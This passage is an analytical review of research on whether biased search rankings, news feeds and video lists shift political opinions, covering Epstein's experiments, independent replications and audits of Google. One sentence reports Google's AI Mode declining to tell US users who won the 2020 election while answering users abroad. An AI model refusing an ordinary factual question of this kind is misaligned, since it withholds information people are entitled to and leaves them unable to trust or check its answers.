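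The main test had a serious weakness, because it measured how far people moved but ignored the direction. Suppose that after a balanced list, half of a group moves up one point and half moves down one point. If a biased list then moved everyone in another group up one point, the average distance would be the same, and the test would miss the list's powerful influence. Draws and colleagues had planned to include direction, but dropped it because half the lists favoured each side, so opposite shifts could cancel out. They could have avoided this problem by measuring movement towards whichever side the list favoured.

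They did report the direction in their exploratory results. In this table, a positive change is a move towards supporting the statement.

| Bias | Average change, supporting pages first | Average change, opposing pages first | Supporting share of pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | +0.13 | +0.11 | 53% and 49% |
| Moderate | +0.21 | +0.04 | 66% and 44% |
| Extreme | +0.50 | −0.17 | 74% and 32% |

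With extreme bias, the two groups ended up 0.67 points further apart than they started. Chance would rarely produce an increase that large (p = 0.01), but the researchers had not preregistered this test, and the result would not have met the strict threshold of 0.006 they set for their main tests. The ranking probably moved opinions in the direction Epstein and Robertson would have predicted.

The last column suggests that the order of results changed opinions mainly by changing which pages people read. People opened the first result about 55% of the time and results from sixth place down about 15% of the time, so those who saw an extreme list mostly read one side. The larger the share of supporting pages among those a person opened, the more supportive that person became (a correlation of 0.34). Given this correlation and the spread of the answers, the difference between opening 74% and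 32% supporting pages would predict a gap of roughly 0.55 points. The observed gap was 0.67 points, which leaves little to be explained by any extra weight people gave to high-ranked results.

This rough estimate assumes that reading the pages caused the change. People who were already starting to favor one side might instead have chosen its pages. Draws and colleagues found no sign that people's initial views influenced which side's pages they opened, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

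A more direct check used the 77 participants who read equal numbers of pages from each side. If position mattered in itself, their opinions should have shifted towards the side at the top, but they did not (p = 0.85). But if their answers varied as much as everyone else's, a test on 77 people could easily have missed a gap of half a point.

The 2015 result still holds, because only the order of results differed between the groups. But an exposure effect helps explain the shift. Even without blind faith in search engines, someone who reads five articles favouring Gillard and none favouring Abbott has an ordinary reason to prefer Gillard.

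The gap of 0.67 points in Draws and colleagues' study is 11% of the length of a seven-point scale. In Epstein and Robertson's online experiment with the Australian election, the bias groups diverged by about 30% of the length of the scale. Exposure may also help explain why the 2015 effect was larger. Draws and colleagues' participants could find the other side by scrolling down a single page, while Epstein and Robertson spread 30 results over five pages and put those most favorable to the rival candidate on the last one. Participants in the online experiment also knew almost nothing about the candidates.

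### People who opened an article and people who did not

If exposure is the main mechanism, a biased list should have little influence on people who never open a page. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence on this. Their main aim was to build an automatic score for ranking bias, which they call "indexical bias". The score runs from 0 for the most balanced order of a set of documents to 1 for the most one-sided.

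To test whether the score was related to opinions, the researchers recruited American adults and showed them a statement, such as that anarchism is a viable alternative to the power of the state. Participants rated their agreement from −3 to 3, used a list of up to ten results, summarised their opinion with quoted evidence, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either the most balanced order of results or the most one-sided. They ran 200 trials with articles written by a language model and 225 with real pages from Google.

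Across all the trials in each set, the order did not significantly predict the final opinion, but most participants had not opened anything. They clicked on an article in only 19 trials with artificial articles and 99 with real pages. In these 118 trials, a one-sided order was associated with a shift of about 0.37 points towards the favoured side (p = 0.032). Draws and colleagues' extreme lists imply almost the same shift, 0.33 points (half of their 0.67-point gap), on a scale of the same length.

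People who looked only at titles and excerpts still saw which side came first, so their opinions should have shifted too if a high position were persuasive in itself. This is weak evidence against an order effect, though, because they may have barely looked at the list. Participants also chose whether to click after the researchers had assigned the order, so those who clicked were not a random group and may have been more interested or more open to persuasion. Ziems and colleagues did not report testing whether the effect differed between people who clicked and people who did not.

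They also pointed out that their model explained about half of the variation in final opinions among people who clicked. This is little evidence about the effect of ranking, because the model explained 47% of the variation across all trials with real pages, where order had no detectable effect. Most of its explanatory power must come from people's initial opinions.

### Medical questions with a correct answer

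Researchers can mark answers to medical questions as right or wrong, which they cannot do with a voter's final choice. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) used such questions in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* to vary the majority view in the search results and the position of results separately. They asked 60 students at a Canadian university about ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag. The students could answer that a treatment helps, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, systematic summaries of clinical evidence.

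Each student answered two questions without searching and eight with a page of ten search results for each. On some pages eight results were right and two were wrong, and on the others the numbers were reversed. The researchers also placed the highest-ranked correct result either first or third.

| Results shown | Highest correct result | Correct answers | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
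| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly right | First | 70% | 6% |
| Mostly right | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly wrong | First | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly wrong | Third | 23% | 41% |

Students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than if they had picked one of the three answers at random. When asked whether cinnamon helps with diabetes, six of the 12 students who did not search gave the correct answer, that it does not, compared with none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results.

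The majority view changed accuracy by 42 percentage points. The position of the highest correct result changed it by 11 points on the mostly right pages and not at all on the mostly wrong ones, and its overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Its effect on answers that were the opposite of the truth was closer to significance (p = 0.06). This supports the exposure explanation, but the two changes differed greatly in size. Going from mostly wrong to mostly right replaced six of the ten results, while the change of position moved the first correct result by only two places.

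Pogacar and colleagues also changed which pages people could read, whereas Epstein and Robertson deliberately kept the pages the same. The order of results and the choice of pages are harder to separate on a real search engine, where thousands of pages may match a query and the ranking also determines which ten appear on the first page.

Students who said they knew a treatment well were less likely to be misled. When most of the results were wrong, they answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the other students (p = 0.04), but they still did no better than students who had not searched at all.

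### Training people to distrust the top result

Epstein's group theorises that people learn to trust the top results by looking up simple facts, and it has produced the main experimental evidence for this theory. Epstein and Li estimate that about 86% of searches are for simple facts. They call the learning process operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a behaviour.

Epstein and Robertson (2016), in *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?*, tested this on 168 eligible American voters. Before researching political candidates, participants practised by looking up simple facts. The top result always contained the correct answer for half of them, the high-trust group, while for the low-trust group the answer could be anywhere except the top two places. Both groups then saw biased rankings about candidates. Epstein and Robertson reported a shift of 44.2% in the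 high-trust group and 17.1% in the low-trust group, and only the larger shift was statistically significant.

They described these figures as the percentage of participants who shifted, but neither percentage is possible in a group of 84 people. The figures are probably VMPs. If each group started almost evenly split, the favoured candidates gained about 19 votes on a base of 43 after high-trust practice and 7 on a base of 41 after low-trust practice. The "dramatic difference" between the groups would then be about 12 votes. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ.

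The full paper, by Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich, appeared in January 2024, a month after Epstein attached it to his Senate testimony. The increases in the paper are 34.6% and 17.1%, based on only 355 of the 551 participants. Leaving out more than a third of the sample is a problem because random assignment makes groups comparable only if the researchers keep everyone in them. Practising on a search engine that makes answers hard to find is tiresome, and the people who complete it properly may be unusually patient readers who might have resisted a biased ranking without any training. Analysing all 551 people in their randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem.

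Even if the training worked, it might not have done so by changing how much people trusted the top result. People who have just learned that answers lie further down the list have a good reason to scroll. They would then open more pages from the other side, which would shrink an exposure effect even if they trusted the top result as much as before. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare people from both groups who had read the same pages.

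### Artificial intelligence, fracking and sexual orientation

Epstein and Li tested whether biased rankings also change opinions outside elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans through Mechanical Turk in March 2016 and published the results eight years later. Each person researched one of three questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs on the topic. The procedure otherwise followed the election experiments, and the biased lists had no mask.

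| Topic | People in bias groups | Choosing the favoured view | Increase | Shift in points | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 → 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 → 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 → 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 | 28.6% |

On an 11-point scale, opinions moved towards the favoured view by an average of about 1.0 point for artificial intelligence, 1.2 for fracking and 0.9 for sexual orientation. The effect was smallest for sexual orientation, the topic people knew best. They rated their familiarity with the arguments about it at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 3.1 for artificial intelligence and about 4 for fracking. This fits the pattern from the election experiments, but three topics are too few to show that familiarity reduced the effect.

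In the experiments with politicians, a favourable ranking mostly kept a candidate's ratings from falling, but in these tests it improved people's impression of the favoured view. On artificial intelligence, their impression of the favoured side rose by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale, and their impression of the other side fell by 0.76. Perhaps the pages on these topics relied less on attacking the other side than pages about politicians do.

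Epstein and Li suggested that search rankings might influence opinion on "perhaps any topic" about which people have no strong view, though they acknowledged that three topics can't establish this. They also saw no reason the findings would be hard to replicate in 2024, because search engines had changed little since 2016. That argument is weaker now that most American searches end without a click. The experiments also don't help separate the effect of trust from that of exposure, because the researchers again filled the top of each biased list with results favoring one side.

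### People who already have an opinion

Two independent experiments studied people whom Epstein and Li would mostly have excluded. In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) showed 255 people ten search results each, on either abortion or whether obesity is a disease. In the biased lists, the first six results all took the same side. When these top results supported a participant's view, 72% of the pages opened did too, compared with 28% when the top results opposed it.

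Participants' opinions did not shift toward the side they mostly read. Only 4% of those who saw the opposing side first switched sides, compared with 6% of those who saw a balanced list and 12% of those whose own side came first. People with strong opinions hardly changed their views. This limits the exposure explanation to people who are still open to persuasion. The task may have contributed to the result, because Rieger and colleagues asked participants to imagine preparing for a mock debate, and a debater can collect the other side's arguments without accepting them.

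Thirteen undecided people in this experiment saw a biased list. Four adopted the majority view, four the minority view, and five stayed undecided. The group is far too small to be evidence for or against SEME.

Wang and Liu had 1,321 people search three times in a row about zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networks in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024). They varied how many of the three lists of results were biased and when the biased lists came, and found no significant difference in how much opinions changed. On average, participants moved 0.76 points towards the middle of the scale after the first search and hardly moved after the other two. Some of this movement would probably have happened without any search, because Wang and Liu excluded everyone who started in the middle, and people who give an extreme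 answer tend to give a milder one when asked again.

Their biased lists also put the participant's own side first, so the experiment tested whether a ranking can strengthen an existing opinion rather than whether it can persuade someone undecided.

### Which replications are independent

Epstein and Li wrote that other studies had partially or fully replicated SEME "multiple times", and cited 15 works. At least eight of them come from Epstein's own group. Two of those eight don't repeat the ranking experiment: one is about whether people disclose personal information online, and the other about targeted messages on Twitter. The list also includes an independent study by Pogacar and colleagues, but it mainly changed which pages people saw.

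AIBRT's *internet studies*, the publication list of Epstein's institute, includes Epstein and Li's experiments and the training experiment. The simulated YouTube experiment also comes from the institute. The British replication comes only partly from it, since Epstein led the study but Robertson had by then moved to Northeastern University.

| Study | Epstein's institute? | Participants | Did opinions follow the ranking? |
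|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Li | Yes | 1,137 | Yes, on all three topics |
| Epstein and Robertson, training experiment | Yes | 168 | Yes after high-trust practice, unclear after low-trust practice |
| Pogacar and colleagues | No | 60 | Answers followed the majority of results; the effect of position was unclear |
| Draws and colleagues | No | 364 | Not in the main test; probably yes with extreme bias |
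| Ziems and colleagues | No | 425 trials | Only among people who opened an article |
| Rieger and colleagues | No | 255 | No, but nearly all had an opinion already |
| Wang and Liu | No | 1,321 | No, but all had an opinion already |

The institute's experiments have produced clearer and larger effects than the independent ones. That alone is no reason to distrust them, because the experiments also differ in design. Epstein's group shows people without firm views 30 results over five pages. The independent teams used about ten results on one page, and two of them studied people who had already taken a side. None of the five independent teams asked people to choose between election candidates. An outside team could settle much of this by repeating the online experiment with its original five-page lists and recording which pages each person read.

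Recent independent papers have tended to cite the effect or extend it to new formats. For example, *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), by researchers at Delft, examines how search results and AI-generated podcasts together influence attitudes on controversial topics. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes SEME as strongest among users without firm prior opinions, which matches the evidence. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) defines SEME as people's tendency to trust the majority viewpoint in search results. This definition matches the exposure explanation, but Epstein and Robertson coined the term for the effect of a biased order.

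## Whether real search engines favour a candidate or party

The experiments show what a biased ranking could do to undecided voters, but not whether Google or any other company has used one, because Epstein and Robertson chose the order of the results themselves. Finding out what voters see takes an audit, and auditors have to work out why a list leans towards one candidate. The search engine may have favoured that candidate's pages, or most of what people have published about the election may lean the same way. The experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pages and changing only their order.

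### Separating the ranking from the material

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, devised a way to tell these apart. They give each item a score s, from −1 if it fully favours one side to +1 if it fully favours the other. The input bias (IB) is the average score of all n items relevant to the query:

IB = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

This is the slant a reader would meet, on average, in relevant items picked at random. The output bias (OB) is the slant of the ranked list, with more weight on the top. To calculate it, number the results by rank, take the average score of the top result, of the top two, of the top three, and so on down to rank r, and then average those averages:

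B(i) = (s₁ + … + sᵢ) / i

OB = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r.

The ranking bias (RB) is whatever the ranking has added:

RB = OB − IB.

On a list of ten, the formula gives the first result 29% of the weight and the second 19%, close to their shares of clicks in Chitika's 2013 data.

Suppose that only four relevant pages exist for the imaginary mayoral race between Hart and Lowe. Two favour Hart (+1 each), one is neutral (0) and one favours Lowe (−1), so the input bias is 0.25. If both Hart pages come first, then the neutral page, then Lowe's, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.25. Their average is 0.73, so the ranking has added 0.48 to the input bias.

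| Order of the four pages | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, Hart, neutral, Lowe | +0.25 | +0.73 | +0.48 |
| Hart, Lowe, neutral, Hart | +0.25 | +0.31 | +0.06 |
| Lowe, Hart, neutral, Hart | +0.25 | −0.19 | −0.44 |

Every row has two pages for Hart and one for Lowe, so someone who only counted pages might conclude that the search engine favours Hart even in the last row, where the ranking helps Lowe.

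Even a large ranking bias does not prove favouritism. The formula compares the list with a random order, which is not how a search engine should order pages. If the Hart pages are more informative, a ranking based only on quality will put them first.

Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to Twitter's search function in December 2015, during a week with one Republican and one Democratic primary debate. They ran 25 political queries every ten minutes and saved the top 20 tweets. For the input, they collected all 8.2 million tweets that contained the search terms. They inferred each author's likely party from the accounts the author followed and scored the tweets accordingly, with positive numbers for Democrats.

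| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates, average | +0.38 | +0.14 | +0.52 |
| Republican candidates, average | +0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Hillary Clinton | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Donald Trump | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | +0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |

On average, the ranking moved results towards the candidate's own party. Trump was an exception. Democrats already wrote many of the tweets about him, and the ranking moved those tweets further up. Sorting tweets only by retweets would have produced much the same ranking bias for most candidates (−0.46 for Bush, for example), so popularity probably explains most of that bias, without anyone having intended it, even though the output for Clinton and Trump alone might suggest that Twitter was helping Clinton. The wording of a query also affected the output bias, which was 0.53 for "republican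 debate" and 0.31 for "rep debate".

The scores are rough, because a Democrat can post something neutral or even helpful to a Republican. When paid raters judged the tweets themselves, their ratings usually matched the author's party for strongly partisan tweets but had little relation to it for mild ones.

The larger difficulty is that the method requires the full set of items from which a search engine selects its results. Twitter let researchers collect the tweets its search function chose from, but Google does not publish the set of pages it considers relevant to a query, so anyone auditing Google has to find a substitute for that set or work without it.

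### Epstein's monitoring projects

Epstein has recorded real search results since 2016. He recruits voters, whom he calls field agents, and software on their computers copies what the search engines show them. He calls these results "ephemeral experiences" because they normally vanish once the user has seen them and leave no record for a regulator to inspect.

In 2016 Epstein's panel of 95 people in 24 states supplied about 13,000 election-related searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. His team saved the pages that the results linked to and paid online workers to rate how far each one favoured Clinton or Trump. He reported that Google's results favoured Clinton in all ten positions on the first page, in both Democratic and Republican states.

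The later projects were much larger. Epstein's team saved more than 1.5 million records around the 2020 elections and more than 2.5 million before the 2022 midterms. In May 2024, Epstein told a Texas Senate committee that the panel included more than 14,500 registered voters in all 50 states and that the archive held more than 90 million records. He also testified that Google was sending liberally biased results to liberals, moderates and conservatives in Texas, and that its reminders to register to vote were reaching Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans.

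Epstein estimates how many votes slanted results shift by combining the slant he measures with the effects found in his experiments. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2019 that biased results had given Clinton at least 2.6 million votes in 2016, and that he knew the number because his experiments had measured how biased results shift votes.

In his Texas testimony, Epstein gave a larger range for the 2024 presidential election, saying that Google could shift at least 6.4 million votes and as many as 25.5 million, or 4% to 16% of the roughly 155 million cast. If these figures refer to the change in the lead, Epstein and Robertson's own formula, W = i × u × VMP, gives the share of all voters who would have to be undecided and searching online. With the VMP of 11.5% that his group measured for Trump and Clinton after one search, that share is 36% for the lower figure and 143%, which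 is impossible, for the upper one. With the VMP of 22.6% from three searches, the shares are 18% and 73%. If "shift" means votes that change sides, all of these shares double.

Epstein's group tested rankings that were nearly as biased as it could make them, and the slant in real search results is presumably milder. Without experiments at several levels of bias, nobody can estimate how many votes a measured slant would shift.

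Critics have mostly attacked the sample. Hillary Clinton replied in 2019 that the 2016 research rested on 21 undecided voters, and Google called Epstein's claim inaccurate and long since debunked. Epstein has answered doubts about the effect on votes by pointing to his experiments, and he has since built a far larger panel. The larger panel helps with chance and with differences between states, but it does not show what a neutral search engine would have returned. Raters who score the pages on a results list measure its output bias, and in 2016 the available material was lopsided. Of the 100 largest American newspapers, 57 endorsed Clinton and two Trump, so a search engine with no preference could easily have returned more pages favouring her.

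Epstein has a partial reply to this too. He has reported that Google's results leaned further towards Democrats than those of its rivals, which draw on the same web. The comparison is sensible and suggests that Google ranks differently, but it can't show which search engine, if any, is neutral.

He also argues that monitoring works. He testified that Google stopped interfering in Georgia's runoff elections immediately after Senator Ted Cruz wrote to its chief executive in November 2020, and that its search results became steadily less biased in the six months after the national panel went public in November 2023. Both claims rest on before-and-after comparisons with no control, so changes in the news could also explain the differences. The testimony was partly an appeal for money, as Epstein told the senators that a permanent system would need $50 million. In 2015 he said there was no evidence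 that any search company had tried to manipulate an election, but by 2024 he was saying that Google had flipped "hundreds" of elections, including the 2020 presidential election. The reference list he gave the Texas committee includes journal articles on the experiments, but only conference papers, posters and magazine pieces on the monitoring.

### Robertson's audits and other academic work

*Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) sorts the methods academic auditors use to score search results into three groups. Some score a website by its audience, some analyse the words on the page, and some ask people to rate the page. The choice of method can change the score, because a site with mostly Democratic readers may carry an article that helps a Republican.

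Robertson later audited Google by the first method. After Trump's inauguration in 2017, he and colleagues at Northeastern University recruited 187 people to install browser extensions that saved their results pages. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), they scored each website by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared it on Twitter. They adapted the weighting of Kulshrestha and colleagues and found that results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top. Google's ranking therefore put the average slant of a page further right than it would be if every result counted equally. The direction and size of the overall slant varied with the query.

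That result is some evidence against the idea of an algorithm built to help Democrats, but it is not decisive, because the comparison covers only results that Google had already placed on the page. If the search engine had left out relevant conservative sites, the audit would not have detected the omission. *Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit of searches for members of Congress, cites the earlier study as having found limited evidence of political bias.

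In *Search Media and Elections*, Danaë Metaxa and colleagues (2019) searched Google for every candidate for federal office, every day for six months before the 2018 midterms, and collected more than four million links. They found no overall favouritism towards either party. Because they searched for every candidate, they could not pick only striking examples. But they too scored news sources, so the audit cannot show whether individual articles praised or attacked the candidates.

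Robertson next studied whether Google steers people towards partisan news or people find it for themselves. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, he and colleagues recorded the links that Google showed Americans and the links they followed on several hundred thousand results pages, and they published the study in *Nature* in 2023. The preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), reports that differences between what Democrats and Republicans saw were small and inconsistent, and were at least partly explained by their different queries and demographics. The news they chose to read differed more. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the news that strong Republicans read across all their browsing was further right than the news independents read, by 0.10 in 2018 and 0.08 in 2020. The news that strong Democrats read was further left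 than independents' by 0.10 and 0.03.

This is good evidence that Google does not show each party its own news, but it is less relevant to SEME. Comparing the results shown to Democrats and Republicans cannot detect a slant that appears in both. The participants in the 2015 experiments also had no favourite outlet or candidate to look for, so committed partisans' clicks are a poor guide to how undecided voters would behave.

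Google Search may even make news sites' audiences slightly more politically mixed. In the browsing data that Ulloa and Kacperski collected, visitors who reached a news site through Google Search varied more in their political views than those who arrived in other ways (an average variance of 3.59 against 2.92).

*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (Perreault, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that during the 2022 midterms Google often showed government websites for the wrong area, a non-partisan fault that an audit measuring only partisanship would miss. The study ran 161 election queries from 786 places in the United States and collected 3.45 million results pages. Government websites made up nearly 40% of ordinary results, but when a state, county or local government site appeared, it served a different area from the searcher's 71% of the time. A voter could end up reading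 another county's rules, although the correct sites usually ranked higher, which limits the harm.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the audits published up to then, reports occasional partisan leanings that were small but statistically significant. Perreault and colleagues likewise conclude that audits of real search engines have found little evidence for the danger Epstein and Robertson described. Each audit covers only certain queries and weeks, so these reviews do not prove that no such bias exists, but audits should have detected a large and constant bias towards one party's candidates by now.

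### Two audits of the 2024 elections

Two more recent audits found clearer slants, in directions that at first seem to conflict. In *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) used automated browsers to search Google and Bing before the 2024 American presidential election. Both search engines tended to prioritise left-leaning media, though how much depended on whether the query concerned Democrats or Republicans. The researchers describe the results as mirroring partisan divides in the American media, which comes close to attributing much of the slant to input bias.

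Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used bots to type neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for" into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo before the same American election and before the 2024 European Parliament elections. They collected 2,903 first pages of results in the United States and 1,455 in Europe, and measured what the results were about by looking for parties, politicians and issues in the headlines and web addresses.

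In the United States, the four search engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, with a small tilt towards Republicans. They differed more in the issues they showed. Of the issues that appeared in Google's results, 83% were ones that surveys had found to matter more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which most voters care about, the figure was 62%. The issues in Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo results were more balanced.

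So in the same election, Google's results leaned left when measured by outlet and right when measured by topic. These findings are compatible because left-leaning newspapers also write about immigration. Depending on the measure, someone can fairly summarise the data as showing bias in either direction, but neither measure records which candidate a page would persuade people to support.

In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family, and Yahoo and DuckDuckGo mentioned it more than all the others combined. Damião and colleagues went further than most auditors by comparing Google's results with three baselines for how many mentions each party should have received: the 2019 election results, current polls, and each party's share of coverage in popular news outlets. The far right was still overrepresented. The news baseline is the closest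 anyone has come to measuring input bias for Google, which makes this the strongest audit of what the search engine adds.

Even so, a mention can be unfavourable. Many of the radical right's mentions came from news stories, and a headline warning voters about a party counts the same as one praising it. Search engines can also draw on more than coverage in popular outlets.

### The Media Research Center's counts

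The Media Research Center, a conservative American group that campaigns against what it regards as liberal media bias, has published a series of counts that show why the baseline matters. *247-to-29 Imbalance* (Ruiz, 2026) describes the latest, released on 7 December. The group searched Google's news tab for 100 current and former members of Congress and classified the outlets using ratings from AllSides, a company that places news organisations on a left-to-right scale.

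| Names searched | Stories from left-rated outlets | Stories from right-rated outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Republicans | 120 | 23 |
| 50 Democrats | 127 | 6 |
| Total | 247 | 29 |

An earlier count, NewsBusters' *314-11* (2026), covered the top 20 stories on Google News each morning in February. It found 314 stories from left-rated outlets, 162 from centre-rated outlets and 11 from right-rated outlets.

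The imbalance is real. AllSides did its own count of 218 Google News articles in November 2025 and found 73% from outlets on the left and 1% from the right. But the imbalance alone doesn't show whether Google favours the left, because that depends on how many stories each side published. In the Congress count, 89% of the 276 stories came from the left. If left-rated outlets had published 89% of the relevant stories about these politicians, Google would have added no bias. If they had published 60%, an even-handed selection would have contained about 166 stories from the left and 110 from the right, and the count would show a large bias. The group behind the count did not report what share they had published.

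There are reasons to think the true share is high. PolitiFact examined a similar count in 2018 and noted that the broadcast networks, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, CNN and other outlets that publish a great deal every day were all on the left of the chart used for the count. PolitiFact disclosed that the chart placed it on the left too. John Gable, the head of AllSides, similarly attributed the imbalance in his own company's findings that year to most online news coming from a left perspective, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds* (2018).

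A good baseline would also have to allow for relevance. Google's critics have a point here, because if the company's standard for a reliable or authoritative source favours outlets on the left, comparing its results only with pages that meet that standard would hide the bias. The Center's president, David Bozell, also noted that Google tells publishers it aims to expose users to diverse perspectives. The counts are fair evidence that Google falls short of that aim, whatever the cause.

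Outlet ratings also create problems. The group published two versions of its count for December 2025. NewsBusters' *Google News in December* lists seven right-leaning stories, while another version by the Media Research Center (2026) lists nine because it includes two from *The Bulwark*, a site founded by conservatives who oppose Trump, whose articles are unlikely to help his candidates. The order of the stories matters too, but the evidence on it is thin. NewsBusters complained that in February Google News often buried its one right-leaning story of the day towards the bottom, doing so 45% of the time. If that means the lower half of the 20 places, chance alone would put it there 50% of the time.

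One of the group's counts is closer to what the experiments measured because it classifies headlines by slant. Cornelio (2026), in *45 of 87 Trump Headlines on Google News Were Negative, 1 Positive*, reports 45 negative headlines, 41 neutral and one positive over four weeks in October. Determining whether Google favoured negative headlines would require the same breakdown for all headlines about Trump published in those weeks.

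Google has also criticised the method. In the summer of 2026, the Center accused Google News and Apple News of hiding stories critical of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. According to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, a Google spokesperson called the claims "totally false" and objected that the group had checked once a day from a single account, although the feed updates continually and varies with users' interests and location. Dan Schneider of the Center replied that checking at other times had made no meaningful difference. That answers the objection about timing but not the one about personalisation, since the group still tested from one place. AllSides looked only at sections that Google does not personalise, and its figures were just as lopsided, so personalisation is unlikely to explain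 the imbalance.

### What outsiders cannot see

Studies have found only modest personalisation of political search results. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak and colleagues (2013) had 200 people run identical queries on Google and found that personalisation altered 11.7% of results on average, mainly because of the user's location and whether they had logged in. Bonart and Schaer analysed German data from 2017, covering about 1.4 million requests from volunteers' browsers, and also found only a small effect. Robertson and colleagues found little sign of personalisation in 2018. According to Perreault and colleagues, Trielli and Diakopoulos found that people on the left and right in the United States type different queries but get highly similar, mainstream results. Makhortykh and colleagues found in 2024 that location and time had limited effects on ordinary results, though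 the extra boxes around them varied more.

These averages could easily miss the kind of manipulation that Epstein and Robertson feared most, in which a company shows a biased ranking only to selected undecided voters. If one user in 100 received such results, a panel of 95 people would have a 38% chance of containing none of them. A panel of 14,500 would contain about 145. This advantage of a large panel is the best argument for Epstein's project, whatever one thinks of his vote totals. Bots can't detect such targeting, because a company that targets undecided voters has no reason to target a program with no history. The public German data can't detect it either, because they have no lasting identifier for each volunteer, so nobody can check whether the same person kept receiving unusual results.

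Even a large panel would have to compare people who typed the same query at nearly the same moment and rule out innocent reasons for any difference. Google could check directly, but outsiders would need legal access to its records. They also cannot recreate a past results page, because the pages, the news and the algorithm have all changed since. AI-written answers are no easier to check. In October 2026, Google's AI Mode declined to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 election, but it answered people abroad. Google attributed this to a technical gap. Molloy (2026) pointed out in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company could verify that explanation.

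## Experiments that re-ranked social media feeds and video lists

A social media feed is a ranked list too, but nobody types a question to get it. When someone opens Facebook or X, the platform collects posts from the accounts that person follows, usually adds posts from others, and ranks them largely by how likely the person is to like, share or answer them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, call such behaviour at best an indirect proxy for the values users say they hold. (The lead author is Ziv Epstein, not Robert.)

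Most of what people see in a feed is unrelated to elections. Posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of the content American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). But people return to their feeds day after day, so a slight slant could influence them over weeks, whereas the participants in the 2015 experiments searched for a few minutes. YouTube falls between a search engine and a feed, because a visit often starts with a search and the site then queues up one video after another.

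### An imitation YouTube

Epstein's institute applied the 2015 design to lists of videos. Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, built a YouTube simulator called DoodleTube and asked Americans to choose between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk and removed anyone who rated their familiarity with either man above 3 out of 10. That left 959 people in the first experiment and 491 in the second. These add up to 1,450, although the total in the abstract is 1,463.

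All participants could watch the same 40 videos, ordered to favour Morrison, favour Shorten or alternate between them. When a video finished, the one at the top of the sidebar played automatically, and participants could not turn this off. They had to watch for at least 10 minutes and could continue for up to 15.

In the first experiment the VMP was 51.5%. If participants began almost evenly split, as their ratings suggest, the favoured candidates gained about 26 percentage points, compared with 18.6 in the 2015 online experiment. Preferences moved 1.95 points towards the favoured candidate on the 11-point scale, compared with roughly 1.5 in the earlier one.

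Longer exposure probably explains some of this difference. Online participants in the 2015 experiments spent about five minutes on Kadoodle and could leave at any time. DoodleTube users had to stay for at least 10 minutes, and the simulator had queued 57% of the videos they watched. Video may also persuade better than text, but Epstein and Flores did not test a text version of the same material.

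The second experiment added a mask by putting two videos for the other candidate in positions 2 and 3. The share of people in the bias groups who seemed to notice the slant fell from 33.0% to 14.6%, while the VMP rose to 65.6%. Epstein and Flores reported that the VMP was significantly higher with the mask, but their test seems to treat each VMP as a share of participants, the same error as in the study of repeated searches. A rough calculation from the number of people who switched suggests that chance would produce such a gap about one time in seven. The shift on the 11-point scale was almost the same, at 1.97 points with the mask and 1.95 without it. The mask hid the bias from some people without weakening its effect, but there is no good evidence that it made the effect stronger.

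As in the search experiments, the list worked mainly by lowering opinions of the rival candidate. In the first experiment, the average impression of the favoured candidate rose by 0.35 points on a 10-point scale, while the average impression of the rival fell by 2.19.

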